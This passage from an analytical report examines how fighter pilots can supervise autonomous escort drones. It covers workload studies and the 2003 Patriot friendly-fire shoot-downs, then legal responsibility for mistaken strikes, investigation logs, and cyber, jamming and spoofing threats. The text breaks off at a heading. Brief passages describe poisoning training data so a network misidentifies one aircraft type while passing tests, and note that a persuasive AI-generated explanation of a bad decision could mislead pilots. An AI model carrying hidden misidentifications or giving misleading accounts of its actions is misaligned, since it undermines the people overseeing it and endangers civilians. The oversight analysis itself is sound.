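Some research, however, supports larger teams. In the simulations in *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, the largest workable team was always at least as big as the fan-out estimate and depended partly on how software chose which robot the person should help next. But software can put an escort in the queue only if something has detected that it needs help. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024), a study of pilots who supervise delivery drones, suggests that adding aircraft does not always worsen the pilot's performance, since more autonomy can compensate. Delivery drones face no enemy, however, so their neglect times are probably long and fairly predictable.

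The formula also treats the robots as independent. If four escorts can divide a task among themselves, one order may be enough for all four, and the pilot could supervise more of them than the formula predicts.

### What people managed in simulators

Cummings and Mitchell tested their version of the formula on 12 people, who each supervised four simulated uncrewed aircraft attacking air defences. Nine had flown aircraft, but none had operated drones in service. Each person completed two 30-minute sessions, one with 7 events that forced a change of plan and one with 13. The researchers also varied the amount of automated help across four levels, with three people at each level.

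Including the time aircraft spent waiting for the operator's help cut the estimated number that one person could control by 36% to 67%. An estimate of four aircraft would fall to between 1.3 and 2.6. Most of the waiting, 63% in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones, happened because the operator had not noticed that an aircraft needed help.

At the highest level of automation, the aircraft armed and fired their weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. This group had the smallest reduction, but it was still 36%. Each group had only three people, so these percentages are rough. The finding that unnoticed problems caused more delay than queues or slow decisions is probably more reliable, because it held at every level of automation.

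Those operators had no aircraft of their own to fly. Andrews and colleagues used an earlier simulator study in which nine former military pilots each flew a fighter while commanding three uncrewed aircraft. Each pilot had ten minutes to destroy four enemies before a friendly bomber arrived. The researchers used video of the sessions to time each task and build a computer model of the pilot's work, which they ran 1,000 times.

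In the model, an average of 1.58 of the four enemies survived when the pilot had uncrewed aircraft, compared with 3.78 when the pilot fought alone. Average workload rose from about 34 to 42, on a scale where anything above 60 is probably more than a pilot can handle. Workload went above 60 twice, both times when a radio message arrived. The researchers judged the workload manageable but warned that real missions are likely to involve more radio traffic.

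This is the best support among these studies for a ratio of 3:1, though it is indirect. The workload figures come from standard scores for each task, not from measurements of the pilots. The study also compares one fighter with a team of four aircraft, so it shows the value of adding three shooters. Comparing the team with four piloted fighters would show more about what is lost when one person directs the other three aircraft.

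*Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*, a Munich study by Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025), examined awareness more directly. Five military helicopter pilots used touchscreens to assign tasks to as many as seven uncrewed aircraft. At intervals they had to look at a named aircraft on the map, and cameras recorded how long their eyes took to find it. The median time was 0.48 seconds with two aircraft and 0.80 with three. The researchers had expected people to keep track of five to seven aircraft, and concluded that awareness seemed to get worse beyond two. But the median with four was only 0.54 seconds, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The experiment also did not test the pilots' flying, so it provides little evidence of how many escorts a busy fighter pilot could follow.

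### From simulators to real flights

At Eglin Air Force Base, an F-15E and an F-16 worked with two XQ-58s in a practice two-against-two fight beyond visual range. The flight was mainly intended to study the workload and situation awareness of a pilot who flies one aircraft while directing others. Aerospace America reports that the team developed recommendations for cockpit displays, but gives no measurements. The ratio of uncrewed jets to piloted fighters was 1:1, well below 3:1.

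The software at Eglin had to request permission before every simulated shot. Each request takes some of the pilot's attention, and checking the target properly takes additional time. As long as a person approves every shot, better autonomy can reduce interaction time only so far.

The flights of autumn 2026 have not settled how many aircraft one pilot can supervise. After the October flight with one escort, several escorts flew in formation in November, which tested how well they coordinate. In early December two YFQ-42As and two YFQ-44As flew from Nevada to Florida for Emerald Flag, their first large exercise, according to Trevithick and Altman (2026), in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*. An officer from the Air Force unit working out how to use the escorts said in September that their part would be small, and that building trust would matter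 as much as checking the radios. The Air Force has not yet reported any results.

Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior officer in the Air Force's acquisition office, warned at a conference on 1 December that "we risk drowning people in the data" once all the aircraft and sensors are connected. This was his judgement rather than a measurement, but others in the programme have said similar things. In AFA's *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026), the transcript of a February panel, Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the same experimental unit, called the mental burden of managing escorts "quite high". He expected it to fall as the autonomy improved.

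That may happen, but the 36% reduction in Cummings and Mitchell's most automated condition suggests that autonomy will not remove the problem. It seems plausible that one pilot could supervise three escorts when they need little attention. None of these simulator studies or flights tested a fighter pilot supervising eight escorts.

### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

Supervision can fail even when a crew has only one weapon to watch. The standard example is the Patriot air-defence system, whose crews have very little time to overrule its software. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

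The first incident involved a British Tornado that a Patriot battery's software had classified as an anti-radar missile. SpaceNews' *Congress Wants More Details on Missile Defense Work* reports that a Patriot locked on to an American F-16 two days later, and that another Patriot hit a US Navy F/A-18 about a week after that. The F-16's pilot responded to the lock-on by attacking the radar, and the Patriot did not shoot the aircraft down.

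US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the loss of the Tornado on a faulty IFF transponder aboard the jet. It found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules and fired in what they believed was self-defence, as Aerospace Daily & Defense Report noted at the time. A faulty transponder can explain why the Tornado did not appear friendly, but not why the software classified it as a missile.

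The Army already knew that the system was poor at identifying aircraft. An internal briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) said that earlier exercises in the region had revealed "too many points of failure". It recommended that crews operate the system manually rather than automatically. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, investigated all three incidents. According to SpaceNews, it found that the Patriots had too much autonomy and that their crews should have played a larger part in choosing targets. The board also found that the military had failed to combine the Patriot's data with data from other sensors. It was puzzled that the identification problem had never attracted enough support for a "robust fix", according to a passage quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*.

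According to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*, the board still called the Patriot a "substantial success" because it appeared to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. On those figures, two of the eleven objects Patriots shot down were friendly.

*Machine Failing* (2024) traces the accidents further back, to a disconnect between the soldiers who used the Patriot and the contractors who wrote its software. It argues that a better organisational culture in the Army could not have prevented the malfunction. Manual operation may therefore not be a complete remedy. A crew that fires manually may well make the same mistake if its only evidence is a wrong label on a screen. It needs a second source of information and enough time to compare the two.

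A pilot with a single escort could be in the same position. The fan-out formula measures how often the pilot has time to respond, but it does not account for whether the pilot can tell that the escort is wrong.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Cropsey wants the controls to be as intuitive as a phone, which is complex inside but simple to use. Jensen said that pilots should not need a manual for the tablet, just as they don't need one for a smartphone. Colonel Helfrich, the programme's head, told the same panel that the display had worked in an F-22 in flight as it had on the ground, but that does not show how much it reduces workload.

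Cummings and Mitchell's experiment shows why designers should measure how decision aids affect operators. One of their aids highlighted periods when the operator would be busy and suggested changes to the schedule. Operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they missed aircraft that needed attention. A simpler screen is also risky, because its designers have to decide in advance what to leave out, and they might omit the one detail that identifies an airliner.

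The evidence for giving goals instead of detailed orders is slightly better. The Air Force calls the pilot a "quarterback", after the player who calls the plays in American football. Helfrich said that pilots who tried the system in simulation at first wanted to see and control everything, but later asked for less information and gave the escorts whole plays to carry out. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, operators also dealt with each problem faster at the two higher levels of automation. The reduction in workload probably comes mostly from giving fewer orders, because the type of order made little difference in Andrews and colleagues' model, where a high-level command such as "attack target" scored 6.6 for workload and a low-level one such as "turn left" scored 7.3. However, a pilot who gives fewer orders may lose track of what the escort is doing.

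Displaying the escort's intentions could help with that. If the screen showed that an escort was about to turn towards a particular aircraft, the pilot could object before it turned. The Eglin team recommended ways to show this, and Shillig and colleagues suggest having uncrewed aircraft announce aloud when they arrive. Neither group has published a test of whether such displays help pilots catch mistakes. In the Munich recordings, pilots who lost track of an aircraft often looked first at another one, usually one they had handled recently. Researchers could test a new display by counting how often this happens with and without it.

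Another option is to give the work to somebody who isn't flying. A two-seat fighter has a second crew member, and at Woomera an operator in the radar plane took charge of the Ghost Bat. Jensen expects dozens of people to deal with an escort over a day. Sharing the work would relieve the pilot, but at each handover two people could understand the situation differently. The Woomera test showed that an operator in a command aircraft can supervise one escort, but it did not measure workload or compare the operator with a pilot working alone. A similar comparison was possible at Eglin, because an F-15E has two seats and most F-16s have one.

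Training is the remedy air forces can apply soonest. Heather Penney, a former F-16 pilot at the Mitchell Institute, a think tank linked to the Air & Space Forces Association, argued in 2022 that the Air Force should involve pilots early so that they understand and trust the escorts. In her view, teamwork with people would matter more to the escorts' success than their weapons or sensors (Losey, 2022, *Air Force must build trust to add drone wingmen, report says*). Helfrich said pilots came to trust the software after seeing it perform a task hundreds of times in simulation. But repetition may produce too much trust if the software always succeeds. Pilots also need to practise with escorts that misidentify aircraft, lose their links or misinterpret an order, so that they learn when to check.

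The Air Force could measure whether this works by asking pilots to predict what an escort will do and comparing their answers with what happens. Real flights can also provide data on trust. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2025) used earlier test flights of a two-seat light aircraft fitted with autonomous software to study how trust developed among the people involved.

Jensen also wants pilots to be able to ask a large language model after a flight what the escort did and why. That would be easier than searching through code, as engineers do now. But the explanation would have to come from the escort's recorded data, because a convincing story about a bad decision could make the pilot trust the escort more.

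## Who answers for unlawful or mistaken harm

A pilot who approves a shot at an aircraft that software has wrongly labelled as hostile makes the last decision but may not deserve most of the blame. Who is responsible also depends on the kind of responsibility meant. An officer can be morally at fault without committing a crime, and a government may owe compensation even if no court could convict anyone.

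### Five kinds of responsibility

| Kind | Who can bear it | What it requires | What may follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral responsibility | A person | Some control over what happened, and enough knowledge to foresee it | Blame, or at least a duty to explain |
| Criminal liability | A person | A forbidden act and a guilty state of mind | Punishment |
| Command responsibility | A superior | A subordinate's crime that the superior knew or should have known about, and failed to prevent or punish | Punishment |
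| State responsibility | A state | An act by its forces or officials that breaches international law | Compensation or other reparation |
| A maker's civil liability | A company | Harm from its negligence or a defective product, with no legal defence | Damages |

Most mistakes are not war crimes. The statute of the International Criminal Court covers people who intentionally attack civilians, so a pilot who mistook an airliner for a bomber would normally not be guilty. The First Additional Protocol uses the word "wilfully", which the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took to include recklessness. A pilot who knew the target might well be an airliner and fired anyway could therefore be guilty under the Protocol. Carelessness alone is not a war crime under either treaty, although a country's own military law may punish it as neglect of duty.

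Command responsibility is hard to apply to software. Articles 86 and 87 of the protocol oblige commanders to prevent and punish breaches by people under their command. The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional discussion, suggests using them as the legal basis for reviewing strikes that AI has recommended. But an escort cannot commit a crime, so if its software picks the wrong target and no human has committed a crime, command responsibility does not apply. The commander may still be directly at fault, for example for sending the escort into busy airspace without asking what it could recognise.

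A state can be held responsible even when no individual is found guilty. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice over the airliner that USS Vincennes shot down in 1988, a case that McCarthy (1991) analysed in *U.S.S. Vincennes (CG 49) Shootdown of Iran Air Flight #655*. The Navy court-martialled nobody, but the governments settled in 1996, and the United States paid $61.8 million for the victims' families without admitting liability.

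### Sparrow's argument for a responsibility gap

The best-known argument that autonomous weapons leave nobody to blame comes from the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*. He imagines an aircraft whose software deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Nothing has malfunctioned, and a human who did the same would face trial for a war crime. His argument runs roughly as follows:

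1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if nobody can fairly answer for the deaths it typically causes.
2. It is unfair to blame the programmer, who could neither predict nor control what an autonomous machine would choose.
3. It is unfair to blame the commander, whose orders influenced the machine's choice but did not determine it.
4. Blaming the machine makes no sense, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.

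If all four are true, using such weapons is wrong. Sparrow compares them to child soldiers, who can make their own choices but cannot fully answer for them. He exempts the weapons of his day because he sees them as more like long-range artillery, whose users accept that some shells will miss.

He gives two reasons for the second premise. Makers may have warned buyers that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, and a machine that learns from experience may come to act in ways its makers never foresaw, like children who have left home. A warning cannot create a responsibility gap, since it only moves responsibility to the buyer. The comparison with children fits software that keeps learning in service better than it fits a frozen neural network, because makers can measure before delivery how often a frozen network is wrong.

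Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, compare weapons to bridges. Public authorities decide how reliable a bridge must be, engineers must build it to that standard, and drivers must respect the weight limit. If the bridge collapses under conditions it should have withstood, at least one of them is responsible. Likewise, the makers of an escort would be to blame if it fell short of the required standard, and commanders would be to blame if they used it outside its limits.

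They also use the comparison with child soldiers to argue against the third premise. Joseph Kony, who led the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda, abducted and armed children, and hardly anyone doubts that he is responsible for the people they killed. Giving a weapon to somebody unfit to use it makes the giver responsible.

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) argues that commanders control an outcome if, in all relevantly similar situations, it would happen after they gave a certain order and would not happen without that order. Suppose a commander orders an escort to clear an area. The escort might attack one aircraft, a different one or none, so the commander does not control whether it attacks a particular airliner, but does control whether aircraft in the area face the risk of an attack. Himmelreich concludes that commanders can answer for taking that risk, even when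 they are not to blame for it. Similarly, a mountain rescue chief whose ranger dies on a dangerous mission may have decided correctly but still owes the family an explanation.

This is a good reply to the third premise, but it covers only control. Himmelreich leaves open how much the commander must know. If a commander believes that an escort mistakes one airliner in a million for a bomber, but the true figure is one in a hundred, the commander has accepted a much smaller risk than the passengers face.

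The fourth premise is the hardest to dispute. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues against it, but an air force that scrapped an escort after an accident would only be getting rid of faulty equipment, and the victims' relatives would hardly regard that as justice.

Simpson and Müller also reject the first premise. They accept that a well-made weapon, properly used, will sometimes kill civilians without anyone being to blame, much as a well-built bridge may collapse in a once-in-300-years flood. Somebody may still owe compensation. In their view, such deaths are permissible if the weapon puts civilians at less risk than an all-human force would, and if that risk is as low as technology allows.

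These conditions are reasonable but hard to verify. By the 3/n rule, it would take about 30,000 varied encounters without an error to show that an escort mislabels fewer than one airliner in 10,000. The comparison should also cover the whole war. If escorts halved the number of civilians killed per attack, but commanders ordered three times as many attacks because no pilots were at risk, total civilian deaths would rise by half.

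Robillard (2017), in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, rejects Sparrow's argument altogether and denies that autonomous weapons are wrong in principle. It seems safer to conclude only that Sparrow's second and third premises fail for escorts with fixed, tested software, because makers and commanders control the risk. Those premises would be more plausible for a machine that chose its own aims, which no current escort does.

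A practical gap in responsibility can remain if nobody meets the tracing condition for meaningful human control. An air force could respond by having a senior officer accept responsibility in advance, as Britain's duty holders do. This guarantees that somebody will answer for the harm, but it is fair only if the officer can get the test results and ground the escorts.

### The pilot as a moral crumple zone

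Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that human operators often take the blame for failures of systems they had limited control over, which protects the reputation of the technology. Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, which Airbus had already begun replacing on this model. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly the aircraft themselves. One of them pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift, and the aircraft hit the sea less than five minutes after the sensors froze. French investigators listed several causes, including the crew's training and the aircraft's warnings, but American headlines concentrated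 on the pilots.

Elish traces part of the problem to certification. Authorities treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. When the handover causes an accident, every certified part may have met its standard, which leaves only the pilot to blame.

A pilot directing escorts could easily end up in this position. The pilot may have three to five seconds to judge a label that took engineers years to develop, and the record will show who approved the shot and when. US policy can exempt an escort from senior review if a pilot selects the target, so the pilot's role may spare the programme scrutiny before an accident and lead people to blame the pilot afterwards.

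Some proposed laws could make this worse. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, report that a US Senate committee approved a measure in June to write the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy into law. A rule requiring human responsibility helps only if it identifies the right person, who may not be the last one to press a button.

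Operators who take the blame sometimes deserve part of it. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her and Uber had disabled the car's own emergency braking, but the safety driver had also been looking down. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. With an escort, a fair inquiry would ask whether the pilot had evidence that the label was wrong and enough time to use it. A pilot who ignored an airliner's transponder signal for a minute deserves much more blame than one who saw only the word "hostile" for four seconds.

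Elish chose a few famous accidents and did not measure how often operators take unfair blame. She gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation machine whose faulty software gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. By the time the press reported the accidents, months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Early evidence about the software may therefore protect operators from unfair blame.

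People can also blame the machine too quickly. After a missile hit a school in Iran in 2026 and killed 175 people, mostly young girls, some people speculated that Anthropic's Claude had been involved. According to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, the technology scholar Kevin Baker argued that old information had led a different system, Maven, to the school, which had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. He put much of the blame on people who had failed to update a database.

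### An airliner shot down by three countries

In an invented case, an airliner with 180 people aboard leaves its planned route to avoid a storm near a war zone. Its transponder has failed. A British satellite detects it, but the track takes 40 seconds to reach an American radar plane, and by then the airliner has flown another 10 kilometres. Software on the radar plane, made by an American contractor, finds no flight plan that matches this position and labels the aircraft a hostile bomber. An operator passes the label to an American fighter pilot, who has five seconds to decide and approves an attack. The nearest escort, which is Australian and on loan to the Americans for the mission, fires and kills everyone on the airliner.

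The contractor's tests had shown that the software often mislabelled airliners when its data was more than 20 seconds old. The contractor had warned the Pentagon office that bought the software, but the office never told the squadron. The escort's own camera recorded an airliner before the shot, but nobody had designed its software to compare the picture with the order.

| Who | What they knew | How they could have prevented it | Law that mainly applies |
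|---|---|---|---|
| British satellite staff | The age of the track, but not that anyone would attack on it | Marking the track as too old for targeting | Rules on helping another state |
| The contractor | That the software was unreliable with old data | Making the software refuse to label old tracks | US civil law |
| The Pentagon's buying office | The contractor's warning | Telling the squadron, or restricting the software's use | US military and employment rules |
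| The radar plane's operator | The label, but not the warning or the track's age | Checking with the plane's own radar | The duty of precaution and US military law |
| The pilot | Only the label | Refusing, or asking for a second source | The duty of precaution and US military law |
| The Australian commander who lent the escort | That it would fire without checking its camera | Requiring a camera check or an Australian approval | The First Additional Protocol and Australian law |

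The buying office deserves the most moral blame because it had been warned and had the power and plenty of time to act. The contractor did part of its duty by giving the warning but could have built in a simple safeguard. The pilot had the least time and information of anyone in the American chain.

Probably nobody committed a war crime, since nobody knew that the target was civilian or might well be. Without a crime, command responsibility doesn't apply either. That could change if the software had already mislabelled two airliners that week and a general had kept using it without new checks, because the general might then have been reckless.

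Of the states involved, the United States would have the most to answer for. Its officials had information that would have led the crews to check the target, so it may have breached the duty to take feasible precautions. Australia could share the responsibility, because articles adopted by the UN's International Law Commission in 2001 allow several states to be responsible for the same unlawful act. Under those articles, a state that lends forces to another can still be responsible for what they do if it keeps some control over them. Britain has a better defence, because the articles make a state responsible for assisting an unlawful act only if it knew the circumstances of the act.

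International aviation law also forbids states to use weapons against civil aircraft in flight. In 2025 the council of the UN's aviation agency found that Russia had breached this rule when a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people. Lawyers still disagree about how far the rule allows for honest mistakes in war.

### Suing the United States or the maker

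In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, dismissed claims against the American government by relatives of people killed on the Iranian airliner. A US statute lets people sue the government for negligence but excludes the combat activities of its forces in time of war, and the judges held that this exclusion covered undeclared wars. They reasoned that Congress did not want soldiers to worry about lawsuits in battle. The families also lost their claim against companies that helped to build the Vincennes's Aegis air-defence system.

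Makers have a separate protection, the contractor defence, which comes from a 1988 Supreme Court case, *Boyle v. United Technologies*. A Marine helicopter pilot had drowned after a crash, and his father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inwards. The military's contract required it to open outwards. The court set three conditions for protecting a maker from a claim over a design:

- the government approved precise specifications
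- the equipment met them
- the maker warned the government about the dangers it knew of

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) limited contractors' protection from liability in war zones. A Taliban operative working for a Fluor subcontractor had built a bomb at an American base in Afghanistan, and the Army blamed Fluor's poor supervision. The court voted six to three to let an injured soldier's claim proceed because the military had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct at issue. It repeated *Boyle*'s example that the maker of an air conditioner can still be liable for leaving out a safety feature if the government specified only the cooling capacity.

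A contract for labelling software may resemble the one for the air conditioner. If the Pentagon specified the required accuracy and left the design of the network to the supplier, the supplier would struggle to meet the first *Boyle* condition. The contractor in the airliner case did give a warning, but a contractor needs to meet all three conditions.

The contractor could, however, argue that its software only supplied a label and that the pilot decided to fire. In *Hencely*, the U.S. Supreme Court left room for protection where a lawsuit really challenges the military's own decision. *Hencely* concerned the supervision of a worker on a base, so a court could still dismiss a claim over a missile shot, as the Ninth Circuit did.

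Learned software complicates the law further. In *Bentzlin v. Hughes Aircraft Co* (1993), the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California noted that *Boyle* covered design defects and had not directly addressed manufacturing defects. With a missile, the difference is usually clear, because a badly made one differs from its drawings. But if a supplier accidentally trains one version of a neural network on mislabelled images, it is unclear whether the defect is one of design or manufacturing.

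Congress could change these rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) sets out options that range from overruling *Hencely* to limiting protection to contractors who followed specific government orders. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reports that defence companies are likely to reconsider their risks and prices. Higher prices might be worthwhile if they paid for better testing, but companies could also spend the money on insurance and lawyers.

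### How secrecy blocks lawsuits

Even a family with a valid claim may be unable to prove it, because the state secrets privilege lets the US government withhold evidence if disclosing it would harm national security. *Zuckerbraun v. General Dynamics Corp* arose from an Iraqi missile attack on the frigate USS Stark in 1987, which killed 37 sailors. The estate of one of them sued companies involved with the ship's weapons. The privilege covered information about both the weapons and the rules of engagement, and the courts dismissed the suit because the estate could not make its case without that information.

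In a related case, *Bareford v. General Dynamics Corporation*, the trial court also dismissed the claim because a trial would have revealed secrets. The families told the Fifth Circuit that they could rely on 2,500 pages of public material, including statements from the Stark's former captain and two former General Dynamics employees, but they lost their appeal. In 2008 the Army secretary also claimed the state secrets privilege over the Patriot system's design and rules of engagement in a lawsuit about a shoot-down.

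Secrecy can also stop a government from enforcing a contract. JURIST's *Supreme Court rules on breach of contract suit involving state secrets* (2011) describes a dispute over a cancelled stealth aircraft. The court left the Navy and its contractors as they were because secrecy prevented it from deciding a central issue. A contractual right to inspect software may therefore be of little use if it has to be enforced in court.

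Military investigators can see secret evidence, so secrecy hinders them less. The public may still have to wait for their findings, as it did for a year after the Gettysburg shoot-down. If an accident involves several countries, investigators with security clearances from each of them could examine the secret evidence and publish their conclusions without the technical details.

### The evidence an investigation would need

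*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a US Defense Department institute in Hawaii, argues that AI could make commanders more accountable. People under stress often cannot explain afterwards why they acted as they did, whereas a machine can record the information it used and the options it rejected. That helps only if someone designs the machine to keep the right records. If the log showed only "hostile" and "approved", most of the blame for the airliner would fall on the pilot.

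A useful log would include the original track and when it was measured, the software version, the label and its stated confidence, and a copy of what each person saw on screen. It would also record every approval and cancellation, and what the escort's own sensors detected. Because the escort could be shot down, it should send the most important records to another aircraft during the flight.

An article in The Cove suggests that operators read out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model's identifier and any doubts about the data, and that the commander acknowledge each one before authorising a strike. This might work in the article's 90-second scenario, but not in the five seconds a pilot has. For fast decisions, machines would have to record these details automatically.

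The aircraft's clocks also have to agree closely enough to show the order of events. Suppose the radar plane's log records a cancellation at 14:03:06 and the escort's log records the shot at 14:03:07. If each clock could be wrong by up to a second, the shot may have come first. Investigators can be sure of the order only when the recorded times differ by more than the two possible errors added together, here two seconds. The logs also need to show when the escort received the cancellation, because a message sent before the shot may have arrived after it.

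Investigators should be able to rerun the same software on the same track. An air force that updates its software every month therefore has to keep every version it has used in operations. It also needs the right to inspect the supplier's test results and training data, which a licence to use the software may not include. The investigators could then give the software the airliner's track with different delays and see when the label changed. The result would belong in an incident repository like the one Congress left out of its 2026 defence law.

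Allies may be reluctant to share their logs, but they can prove they have not altered them. A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file almost certainly changes the code. If each country sent its partners a hash of its log every minute, it could not rewrite the log later without being found out, and the hashes would reveal nothing about the contents.

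Allies also need to agree in advance on whose rules apply. The Cove notes that Australian commanders answer to Australian law but in practice work to whatever standard a partner has built into its targeting tools. Before lending an escort, Australia could require the American software to show the age of its data, and both countries could agree on who leads an investigation and which records each must hand over.

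Compensation is also easier to arrange in advance. NATO's 1951 agreement on forces stationed in other members' countries divides the cost of many accidents by fixed percentages, or equally when several states are responsible. But it excludes war damage, so allies who fly escorts together in combat would need a separate agreement to pay the families of people killed on an airliner before settling who was at fault.

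## Cyber attack, jamming and dependence on satellites

In the hypothetical airliner case, old data and unreliable software led to an accidental shoot-down. An enemy could deliberately cause the same mistake by interfering with the data. A cyber attack does this through computers and networks, while an electronic attack uses radio waves to block or deceive receivers. The two overlap because a false radio signal can carry data that a computer accepts as genuine.

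### Why a false track can be worse than none

Security engineers try to protect the availability, integrity and confidentiality of data. Data is available if people can get it when they need it, has integrity if nobody has altered or forged it, and is confidential if only authorised people can read it. Jamming attacks availability by drowning out a signal with noise. Spoofing attacks integrity by sending a counterfeit signal that a receiver takes for a real one.

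Suppose a radar plane is tracking an enemy bomber and sending the track to a fighter and its four escorts. If the enemy can read the messages, the bomber's crew learns that the radar has found them and may turn away. If the enemy blocks the messages, the fighter pilot can see that the track has stopped updating, and can wait, use the fighter's own radar or call off the attack.

But if the enemy moves the track 15 kilometres, onto an airliner, nothing looks wrong. The position is recent and the track is labelled "hostile". All five aircraft hold the same track, which may look like five confirmations although it came from a single message. The pilot may approve a shot that nobody would have approved with a blank screen, and a weapons interlock might well allow it.

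Losing a signal can also kill, for example if the enemy blocks a warning about an approaching missile, but people usually notice the loss and so can plan for it. For a similar reason, the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, considers spoofing a greater risk to civil aircraft than jamming. According to its *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), crews notice jamming almost immediately, whereas spoofing can produce a false position without any warning in the cockpit.

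### Where an attacker could get in

| Exposed point | Why an attacker may reach it | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Datalinks | Radio signals travel beyond the intended receiver | Blocked, forged or intercepted messages |
| Satellite navigation | The signals are very faint when they reach an aircraft | Lost or false position and time |
| Ground stations | They have fixed locations and connect to other networks | Loss of control over many aircraft at once |
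| Maintenance laptops | One laptop connects to many aircraft in turn | Malicious software on an aircraft with no internet connection |
| Software suppliers | Air forces trust and install their updates | The same hidden flaw in every escort |
| Training data | There is too much of it to check by hand | A neural network that misidentifies certain aircraft |
| Sensors | They have to look at whatever the enemy presents | Decoys that software labels as real targets |

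Security breaches have already affected military drone systems and government software. In 2009 American forces found that militants in Iraq had recorded Predator drone video sent over an unencrypted link. In 2011 malicious software turned up on computers that supported Reaper crews at Creech Air Force Base. The Air Force traced it to portable hard drives and said the software had never threatened control of the aircraft. In 2020 attackers hid code in an update from the American software company SolarWinds, and up to 18,000 customers, including government agencies, installed the update.

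*Rethinking Satellite Cybersecurity* (2023) reports that some satellite links lack strong encryption, authentication or protection against replay, in which an attacker records a genuine message and resends it later. A replayed order to attack could be dangerous even if the attacker could not read it. CSIS's *The Satellite Encryption Gap* describes academics who intercepted unencrypted satellite traffic with a cheap commercial receiver, and concludes that operators must assume China and Russia can do the same on a larger scale.

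A large constellation of small satellites in low orbit is less affected by the loss of one satellite. However, Ourahli (2026), in *The Earth–Space Interface*, points out that such constellations need more receivers and antennas on the ground, which gives an attacker more places to attack.

Unlike the other points of attack, training data and sensors may be open to an attacker who has not broken into any system. A decoy aircraft on a runway compromises the integrity of an escort's sensor data. Mislabelled training images could have a more selective effect, making a network misidentify one type of aircraft while it still scores well on ordinary tests.

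### The attack on Viasat's satellite network

The best-documented wartime attack on a satellite service took place on 24 February 2022, as Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It targeted the broadband service that the KA-SAT satellite provided to homes and businesses across Europe. The American company Viasat had bought the satellite and its ground equipment in 2021, but Skylogic, a subsidiary of the French operator Eutelsat, still ran the ground network for Viasat.

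Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) describes two attacks that happened at about the same time. Shortly after 03:00 UTC, several modems in Ukraine began to flood the network with traffic, which made it hard for other customers to stay online. As staff forced these modems offline, others took their place. Meanwhile, modems elsewhere on the network were gradually disconnecting. From about 04:15, large numbers disconnected across much of Europe over about 45 minutes, and tens of thousands did not try to reconnect.

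The intruder had entered through a misconfigured virtual private network (VPN) appliance, a device meant to let authorised staff in from outside. From there the intruder reached the part of the network used to manage modems and sent legitimate management commands to a large number of them at once. The commands overwrote essential data in each modem's memory. Aerospace America reports that a laboratory at Johns Hopkins University and an independent Spanish researcher agreed with Viasat on how the intruder got in.

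The security company SentinelOne identified the destructive program as a wiper called AcidRain. According to Digital Watch's *Viasat shares details on KA-SAT satellite service cyberattack*, SentinelOne found with medium confidence that AcidRain had similarities to earlier malware that the FBI had attributed to Russia. The United States, Britain and the European Union publicly blamed Russia that May.

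The attack on Viasat's network cut off several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere. In Germany, the operators of about 5,800 wind turbines lost remote contact with them, though the turbines kept generating electricity. The network was largely stable within hours, and Viasat found no sign of damage to the satellite, its ground infrastructure or the modems' electronics. A factory reset could restore a modem, but sending a new one was often quicker, and the company shipped nearly 30,000 within five weeks.

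The military effect is less clear. Viktor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cyber security official, first described a huge loss of communications, but later said that the armed forces mainly used landlines and kept the satellite service as a backup.

This case gives air forces that rent commercial satellite capacity reason to worry, because they might inspect the company that signed the contract but not the subcontractor running the ground network. The attack also exploited the operator's ability to manage every modem from one place. Air forces will want a similar ability to update hundreds of escorts, and an intruder who gained it could disable a fleet remotely.

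Viasat says that the attack stayed within one consumer section of the network, and that government and aircraft customers on the same satellite, whom it managed directly, kept their service. Viasat had an interest in reassuring those customers, but if its account is right, sharing a satellite is less dangerous than sharing the system that manages the terminals.

### Jamming and spoofing in 2025 and 2026

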